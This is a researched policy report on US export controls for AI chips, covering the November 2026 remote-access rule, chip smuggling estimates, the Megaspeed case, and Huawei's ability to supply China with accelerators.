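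A better arrangement would set a low threshold for reporting customers and have the regulator total each customer's contracts across operators. Every operator would report to a central register any customer renting 1,000 or more H100s. The customer in the example would then need 51 contracts instead of six to stay off the register. It could still use front companies, so the register would have to record who owned each customer. Small operators would only need to file a short form, and officials who had seen all the contracts would investigate.

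### The US rule of November 2026

The American rule of November 19, 2026, sets a low threshold for data centers that serve Chinese companies.

Before that, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could often rent one. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network wasn't subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Since November 2023, a Chinese cloud company had needed a license to receive advanced chips even at a data center outside China, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. But a Malaysian cloud company didn't need one, even if it planned to rent its chips to Chinese customers.

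The new rule controls shipments and transfers of chips according to what the data center will do with them. Since the license applies to exports and to transfers abroad, the rule doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule too broadly, as treating remote access as an export. Wiley says the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access itself.

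An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center anywhere abroad that will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely, so an exporter can't protect itself by refusing to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide on applications case by case, so Chinese customers aren't banned outright.

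The duty can also arise after delivery. If a data center bought its chips for European customers and later starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company, someone there has to get a license. Data centers that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue the service. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a neocloud that needs new chips every year, but much less so for one that is content with the chips it has.

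The threshold for "significant", about 760 H100s, is strict compared with the sizes in the example above, but a customer can still try to split its orders. Contracts with three unrelated operators for about 700 chips each would provide about as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, although the slow links between the sites would make training harder. If the customer linked the sites well enough to run them as one system, the rule's provision on linked data centers might apply. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

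It also matters whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. An operator with ten Chinese customers that each rent 100 H100s would be well under the limit on the first reading and over it on the second.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks videos or products for users, could be hard to enforce. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is an obvious candidate to use it. Epoch AI notes that many recommenders are now large transformers, the same type of model that chatbots use, and the same GPUs can train either. An operator that accepts a customer's word could end up supplying a language model project. To check, it would have to classify workloads in the way Heim and colleagues describe. It would also have to distinguish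 recommender training from language model training, which is harder than distinguishing training from answering users.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt, so Microsoft can expand in Malaysia more easily than a local neocloud can. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it is threatening import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

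AIAIAI.FYI reports that by early December the research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. It also relays reports that Nvidia has asked its partners to stop sending AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and that banks have paused related lending. Some of the cloud business may resume once operators have licenses, so the $12.58 billion figure is a poor measure of the rule's lasting effect.

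Nvidia had already imposed a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese business on its overseas cloud partners, Downing (2026) reported on November 9 in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If the quota is a share of capacity, a partner with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the number at which the government now requires a license.

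### The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was much broader. It set a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, along with exceptions and special authorizations for data-center operators, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Its restrictions depended mainly on where an operator came from and where it wanted to build, while those in the November 2026 rule depend mainly on who the operator's customers are.

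The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could get chips with few restrictions, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could get practically none. In every other country, operators without special status would have shared a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s would not have counted towards the limit.

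Approved operators could exceed the limit. A company from the top tier could apply for "universal" status, which would let it place up to 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and up to 25 percent across all of them. A company from the middle tier could apply for "national" status, which would let it build up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country by the end of 2027. Both would have had to meet security standards.

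The diffusion rule's 7 percent limit would have allowed Google, with 5 million H100-equivalents, to place up to 350,000 in Malaysia. Under the November 2026 rule, Google has no such limit, though its exporters must report their shipments. A Malaysian neocloud without special status would have competed for part of the national limit under the diffusion rule. It now has no numerical limit but needs a license for every shipment.

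The diffusion rule would have made supervision simpler in one respect, because most large data centers in middle-tier countries would have belonged to operators that the US government had already vetted. But it would also have restricted countries that had done nothing to help China. BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, so nobody knows how well the tiers would have worked.

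### Which company in a leasing chain?

All of these rules are harder to apply when different companies own, operate and rent the same chips. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some of its computing power from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and to Google, which is itself a cloud company. Outside investors or the data center's developer may own part of the hardware through a joint venture. An investment fund could therefore own chips that a neocloud operates, Microsoft rents and a start-up uses.

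The chips' owner is often the easiest company to find, since it has valuable assets and has probably borrowed against them. But a fund that leases out chips may have no staff who have ever used one. The operator can see the load on the machines and turn them off, but if it leases whole servers to a reseller, it may not know who the final user is. The reseller knows, but it may be a small company that owns no hardware and could close when an investigation begins.

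The November 2026 rule leaves open which company must apply for a license when a data center starts serving Chinese companies after the original export. The duty falls on the owner, the operator or any "other party making the transfer". That wording lets BIS pursue whichever company it can reach, but each company in the chain can assume that another has applied.

The operator is the best choice for the main duty because it can cut off the user. The operator would need the reseller to identify that user, which resellers will resist if they compete with the operator for customers. Microsoft, for example, wouldn't want to give a neocloud its customer list. Resellers could instead send the names to the regulator, which would tell the operator only whether it may continue service. The owner should be liable if it leases chips to an operator that it has reason to distrust, since otherwise it could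 lease them to a shell company and ignore how they were used.

A chain can also hide how much computing power a customer has. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of two resellers that lease their machines from the same data center in Malaysia. Each reseller sees a customer below the November threshold, but the company has 1,400 chips, nearly twice the limit. The operator, or a regulator with both resellers' records, can add the two contracts together only if the resellers name the same customer.

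## Are upstream controls harder to evade than downstream ones?

A customer can get around a rule on one cloud operator by renting from another. A rule on Nvidia or TSMC is harder to get around, because few other companies make comparable chips. But Nvidia and TSMC don't know where most chips are soon after selling them, so a barred buyer can still get Nvidia's chips through someone who can buy them and pass them on.

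Downstream controls also take effect faster, because an operator can cut off a customer the same day, while a new chip feature takes years to spread.

### An illustration of the trade-off

Suppose the firms a rule binds supply or operate a share C of all AI computing power, and smugglers or disguised customers get hold of a fraction e of that share. Then

leakage = 1 − C(1 − e)

Suppose, for illustration, that an upstream control covers 97 percent of computing power and loses 2 percent of that to diversion. Its leakage is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or about 5 percent. If a downstream control covers 80 percent and loses 5 percent of that, its leakage is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95, or 24 percent. Most of the difference comes from coverage. Even if the operators bound by the downstream control caught every disguised customer, operators outside it would still hold a fifth of the computing power.

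The upstream figure assumes that every chip in use was made under the rule, and it will take time for that to be true. If the installed stock grows 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI finds sales do, and nobody retires old chips, the upstream control does worse than the downstream one for about the first 21 months.

| Time since the upstream rule took effect | Share of the stock made under the rule | Upstream leakage | Downstream leakage |
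|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60% | 43% | 24% |
| 2 years | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| 3 years | 94% | 11% | 24% |
| Long run | nearly 100% | 5% | 24% |

A refusal to sell new chips has no such delay.

A government could use both controls. If they failed independently, 5 percent of 24 percent, or about 1.2 percent, of total computing power would escape both. But if every deception that fooled the upstream firms also fooled the operators, up to 5 percent would escape both. If half of what escaped the upstream control did so through such deceptions, the share would be about 3 percent.

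Assuming that the upstream and downstream controls fail independently probably overstates how well they work together. Of the 5 percent that escapes the upstream control, 3 percentage points come from suppliers outside the rule. If those suppliers are Chinese, most of their chips will go to Chinese operators that allied governments can't regulate. A downstream check can catch a chip smuggled to China only if the chip first passes through a regulated operator, though some of the largest alleged smuggling cases involved a cloud company.

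### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Estimates of chip smuggling to China have risen sharply in three years. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly the low thousands, would reach China in 2023, which it called its best guess (CNAS 2023). Its later report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), put the 2024 total at around 140,000. The newest major estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers computing power smuggled through the end of 2025.

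| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS built a model from press reports of individual deals, assuming that some smugglers use shell companies to buy small lots from resellers, while others set up real cloud companies as fronts and buy large lots. As a rough check, it counted 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though they could easily have exaggerated or advertised the same chips twice.

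Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. One starts with alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this figure to account for allegations that may be false, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each sells. The medians were fairly close, at 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

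The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. Each chip in a known case would represent four smuggled chips at 25 percent, but only 1.25 at 80 percent. The agreement between research groups doesn't resolve this, because their three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

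*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the two countries' customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics from two countries seldom match exactly, but a sixfold difference needs an explanation. If the whole gap consists of AI servers, priced as in the largest US smuggling case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

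Researchers who count only individually documented chips get much smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese university purchases over about six months, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS considers these figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the records.

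Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 1.5 to 8 percent. The 2 percent diversion rate in the illustration is therefore possible but somewhat optimistic. Upstream leakage in the long run would be about 6 percent at the median and 11 percent at the top of the range.

Smuggled chips make up 3 percent of the world's supply but would be roughly a third of China's. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That description is defensible for the global share, but a government that mainly wants to limit China's computing power should measure leakage against China's stock. By that measure, the controls have performed much worse.

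### Prosecutions, and what Huang told the Senate

The largest US prosecution concerns Supermicro, an American server seller. Prosecutors allege that several of its employees sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company in Southeast Asia, and that most of them went on to China. The indictment describes $510 million of servers reaching China in April and May 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that a Supermicro co-founder was among those charged in March 2026, and that the alleged buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data centers. Anyone who compared the order with OBON's electricity supply would have had good reason to question it.

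Other cases are smaller. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that are thought to have reached China. In Singapore, prosecutors have accused the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia cloud partner in the region, of running a smuggling operation. Epoch AI estimates that the Aperia case involves about 10,000 H100s. The chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. A few large buyers may do most of the smuggling, or large cases may just be easier to find. Prosecutors have proved little of the total in court. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were found in Malaysia, the total would fall by about 40 percent.

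Nvidia has changed its position on whether its chips are being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He gave no total for smuggled chips. McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Huang was evasive about how many chips went to Megaspeed.

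Huang partly blamed smuggling on the number of companies between Nvidia and the final user (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). He also conceded in his written testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Both claims support the case for checks further downstream, but they also suit Nvidia because they spread the blame.

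### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed ran Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers, including Alibaba, as Grunewald explains. Renting them out was generally legal before the remote-access rule of November 2026. US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, which would have been illegal. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and nobody has proved it in court.

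Megaspeed began as part of 7Road, a Chinese video game business. According to the Thai news outlet Thairath Online, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder. In November 2023, that company sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud partner.

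Megaspeed changed owners three weeks after the United States tightened its controls to cover companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. With a Singaporean owner, Megaspeed could buy chips without a license. McGuire notes that the company had no customers at the time and no experience running data centers, and that it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. It then got a large commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. Alibaba reportedly lent it money too, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Nvidia had reasons to look more closely before certifying the company, though none of this proves that the Singaporean ownership was a sham.

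By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia's staff counted Megaspeed's equipment that year at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia later said visits to more warehouses had located "substantially" all of them, and Huang has said the company counted every one. Nvidia hasn't published the count. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays a Bloomberg report that two of the eight data-center operators on Nvidia's list of visited sites said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

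Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company became suspicious when Megaspeed wouldn't let Nvidia staff inspect some boxed servers. *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that US investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records the month before, which may also have influenced the decision. Nvidia's top lawyer reportedly gave a White House official a third explanation, bad publicity about Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang. These differing explanations are a good reason for someone other than Nvidia to check the count.

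The ban on direct sales didn't stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia chips. According to Malaysian trade records, it imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newest chips in November 2025, five months after the ban. McGuire suggests they may have come from Aivres, a California server company that had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers.

Aivres belongs to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023. Prokerala's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that Inspur then renamed its California unit Aivres but kept the same offices and staff. The Times linked Aivres to $5.6 billion of technology exports between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of servers with Blackwell chips, and alleged that machines sent to Southeast Asia were later sent to China.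 Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, identifies a second Chinese-owned Nvidia customer in California, and one of the two is an Nvidia "preferred partner".

Nvidia could sell to Aivres without a license because US controls don't prohibit sales to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States. That made Aivres the exporter, so a subsidiary of a blacklisted company was responsible for making sure that a foreign buyer was legitimate. A rule on Nvidia's exports, which on paper covered the market, didn't apply to these chips because Nvidia didn't export them.

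The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its blacklist, the Entity List, on November 23, 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the filing, which cites a "significant risk" of diversion but contains no finding that diversion took place. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to do its own count of the company's chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

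### Did the checks fail together?

Several organizations had a chance to notice that something was wrong at Megaspeed.

| Who could have checked | What they could have noticed | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | A new owner, little money and no experience | Certified Megaspeed four days after the sale |
| Aivres | The same things, plus the delivery addresses | Became a main supplier |
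| Data-center landlords | Whether the machines were in the building | Two said they had none |
| Malaysian customs | Chips arriving after Nvidia's ban | Recorded the shipments |
| US Commerce Department | Chinese links behind a Singaporean owner | Required no license, then blacklisted the company in November 2026 |

The failures at Nvidia, at Aivres and in the licensing system were not independent, because each could result from accepting the same claim that Megaspeed was a Singaporean cloud company buying chips for its own use. If that claim was false, a fourth company checking the same documents would probably have accepted it too. TSMC made much the same mistake with Sophgo. So the common-deception case in the illustration is more realistic than the independent one, at least for controls that rely on the buyer's paperwork.

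The landlords and customs officers had a different kind of evidence. A landlord can see whether the servers are in its building without knowing who owns the tenant, and a customs record shows an import whether or not Nvidia approved it. Somebody had to compare this evidence with Nvidia's sales records, and that seems to have happened only once investigators and journalists became interested. Checks at two layers are much more useful if one relies on documents and the other on a physical count.

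### More features in chips, or more inspectors?

One reading of these cases is that governments should build the check into the chip. CNAS recommends location-verification software, and suggests that BIS could require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips aren't in China before importing more. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that BIS lacks the resources to stop smuggling alone. A location check would be better evidence than a company's registration papers, and it would still work after the chip had changed hands several times.

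Location checks might have helped with Megaspeed because Epoch AI assumes that about 80 percent of its missing chips were Blackwells, which can send signed reports. But a server in a box can't send a report, so a missing one could mean that the chip was in China or only that it was waiting in a warehouse in Malaysia. Someone would still have had to open the boxes, which Nvidia's staff reportedly did not manage to do.

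The other reading is that the controls need more people to enforce them. CNAS, which supports both approaches, calculates that the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit, while BIS's enforcement budget is $55 million a year. CNAS urged Congress to raise the whole agency's budget from $191 million to the $313 million that the White House had requested for fiscal 2026, and to reward whistleblowers. It also wants exporters to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owners.

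CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* focuses on the distributors and shipping companies between Nvidia and the data center. It proposes certifying distributors, requiring them to use approved shipping companies, and replacing paper shipping documents with digital ones that are harder to forge. Rules on chip designers or operators don't cover this part of the chain well, and Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia sells most of its data-center GPUs through intermediaries. But the proposal would also bind many small firms, and a company could avoid the approved shippers by smuggling chips after a legitimate delivery.

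Enforcement abroad also depends on the host country. Under US pressure, Malaysia introduced permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. In October 2026, it announced it had intercepted $12.2 million of servers falsely declared as electric components (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). The seizure shows that customs officers can catch smugglers, but the servers' value is less than half a percent of the gap that Juniewicz found in two years of Malaysian trade data.

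More staff wouldn't fix every delay. Investigators asked for Megaspeed's sales records in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate the company that October, but the department didn't blacklist it until November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, reports that four departments had wanted the listing for months, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly pointed out that the decision belonged to Commerce. By then, the delay apparently came from making that decision rather than from a shortage of investigators.

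Physical inspections of the largest overseas buyers look like the best immediate use of extra money. If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips were in eight-GPU servers, there would be 6,250 machines to find, and a team that checked 200 a day could finish in about a month. Inspectors couldn't visit every small buyer, but location reports could identify which of thousands of owners had chips that had moved or stopped reporting, and BIS could send inspectors to those.

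## How far do suppliers outside allied countries weaken the controls?

Even if inspectors stopped all smuggling, a Chinese developer could still buy accelerators from Huawei. Rules on suppliers in allied countries, even if they cover every supplier, constrain only buyers who have no adequate alternative. A rival chip is adequate only if it is fast enough for the job, it is affordable, and its maker can deliver enough of them in time.

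Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, is adequate for some buyers. Epoch AI finds it does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI assumes it sells for about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. On that assumption, the B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but both chips move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Data movement often limits how fast a chip can answer users, so a company running a chatbot might accept the Huawei chip.

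Huawei's chips would be much less adequate for a very large training run. On paper, matching 100,000 H100s would take about 200,000 of its 950DTs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 this year. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese developers can still train on domestic chips when they have to, at a higher cost.

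### China's own supply chain

Chinese companies now supply much of their home market. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports IDC's estimates for data-center accelerators in the first half of the year. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) puts the totals behind those shares at 678,000 chips from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei, out of about 2 million. Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also design accelerators. A control on Nvidia alone would cover only about a third of the new chips in China. These shares are based on the number of chips, not their computing power, and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, finds Nvidia still ahead for the most demanding work.

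The Chinese designers compete for the same factories. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, describes SMIC as China's only foundry at the 7-nanometer level and reports that it used 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* says Huawei has taken 43 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026 and Cambricon 11 percent, which leaves less than half for the other 13 or so companies that want it. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made on the SMIC process showed that density had improved but energy efficiency still lagged.

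SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the fraction of dies that work, but Huawei's designs suggest that large dies are a problem. If defects fall at random across a wafer, then

yield ≈ e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter phone dies work. At the same defect rate, 18 percent of 665-square-millimeter dies would work, compared with 35 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies. Huawei shrank its dies by roughly that much between the Ascend 910C and the 950, which would give it about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but in smaller chips.

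HBM is scarcer still. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, using memory from several sources.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from China's CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
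| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of these chips would use Chinese HBM, and even that figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei hadn't named its supplier. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. But SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise the number of wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 two years later.

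China is furthest behind in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but hadn't yet made a working chip. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, which would limit SMIC to 5-nanometer-equivalent chips at best for the rest of the decade.

Design software is a less immediate problem. China's largest vendor, Empyrean, is strongest in tools for analog chips. Chinese state media said in 2025 that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens had more than 70 percent of the country's market. But designers already have copies of the foreign tools, and losing updates doesn't stop a factory from making chips that are already designed.

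China is strongest in packaging, because companies such as JCET have done this work for foreign chipmakers for decades. Huawei plans to use that experience to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, which would fit more transistors into a package without finer lithography. Most of the bonding machines this requires come from European companies, and US export controls don't cover them. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack its own, denser dies.

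### What limits the total?

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) named HBM as the bottleneck in September 2025, and Epoch AI agrees for 2026. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) instead blames the shortage of advanced wafers. Both can be right, because Huawei has the largest allocation at SMIC and can run out of memory first, while a small designer with no allocation has no processors to pair with memory. Half of Huawei's chips this year do not use HBM, so the memory shortage limits the quality of its accelerators as well as their number. *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (CNews, 2026) reports that Chinese companies raised prices for new AI chips by as much as 50 percent in two months because memory had become expensive.

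Estimates of Huawei's output differ, but all of them are tiny next to Nvidia's output. The earlier estimates are from *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025).

| Estimate | Huawei's new computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|
| McGuire, high assumptions | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire, middle assumptions | under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | just under 4% in 2026 |
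| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | about 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 |

McGuire's high case for 2025 was 800,000 Ascend chips, double the highest public estimates at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. The production forecasts were therefore too low, but Nvidia's output grew so fast that Huawei's share hardly changed.

The last row of the table shows Nvidia's lead if Huawei had no foreign memory. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total computing power would be nearly 200 times Huawei's. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 while the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to about 9 times. That would still leave Nvidia roughly 100 times ahead, so more memory alone wouldn't be enough for Huawei to catch up.

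Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80 percent of China's AI computing power, so all Chinese designers together would make the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s this year, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. If Nvidia still makes about 60 percent of the world's new computing power, a control on every allied supplier would miss only about 3 percent of the world total, but a much larger share of what Chinese companies can buy.

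Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2028, even though Huawei sped up its plans in September. The gap could narrow after that. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but about as much as Nvidia's output in the middle of this decade. A regulator worried about a fixed level of capability would therefore have to take it seriously.

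### Does denial create the rival?

Nvidia argues that export controls built up its Chinese competitors. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Jensen Huang says the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. Huang testified to senators in December that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. The controls could plausibly help Huawei, because developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to make their software work on Huawei's. They find the bugs, Huawei fixes them, and the next customer has less reason to prefer Nvidia.

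The opposing argument is that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, and that selling it chips adds to its computing power now. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, years before the October 2022 controls. McGuire calculates that 3 million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these chips would supply more than three times the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire 2026 output.

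Events since 2022 partly support each side. Washington let Nvidia sell weakened chips to China for most of the period up to April 2025, and Chinese companies bought well over a million H20s. Buying American chips didn't persuade China to stop developing its own. Huawei continued to develop the Ascend, and The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate that Huawei also stockpiled 2.9 million dies from TSMC.

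On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. By the time Nvidia had permission, the Chinese government was steering buyers towards domestic chips. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Chinese companies need approval to import even the Nvidia chips that US rules allow. Nvidia's shipments to China in the first half of 2026 were 44 percent lower than a year earlier.

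The Chinese government can stop companies from buying, which weakens the claim that sales keep buyers dependent. Nvidia can reply that permission to sell came too late, after the controls had already pushed customers to Huawei. Nobody can test that reply properly without knowing what China would have done if there had been no controls. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) cites industry observers who call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does. The article appeared in Chinese state media, which has a reason to tell Americans that their controls are pointless.

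McGuire interpreted China's refusal of the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. The H200 decision a few months later fits that interpretation, but Beijing's continued limits on purchases fit it less well, unless China is now holding out for Blackwells. A simpler explanation is that China wants some Nvidia chips for its best developers while reserving most of the market for Huawei and other domestic companies.

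The two sides are also partly discussing different layers of the supply chain. Refusing to sell accelerators gives Huawei more customers, but it already has more than it can supply, and refusing to sell lithography machines and HBM limits how many accelerators it can make. Nvidia's argument is therefore a better reason for reconsidering controls on finished chips than for reconsidering those on machines or memory. Even for finished chips, the loss of customers to Huawei would have to outweigh the computing power that sales would immediately add.

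Congress is moving towards passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of the newest, Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, got it into the Senate's defense bill in July. Senator Tim Scott's endorsement was the last approval negotiators needed to include the act in the final package, according to Faisal, but it was not yet law on December 5.

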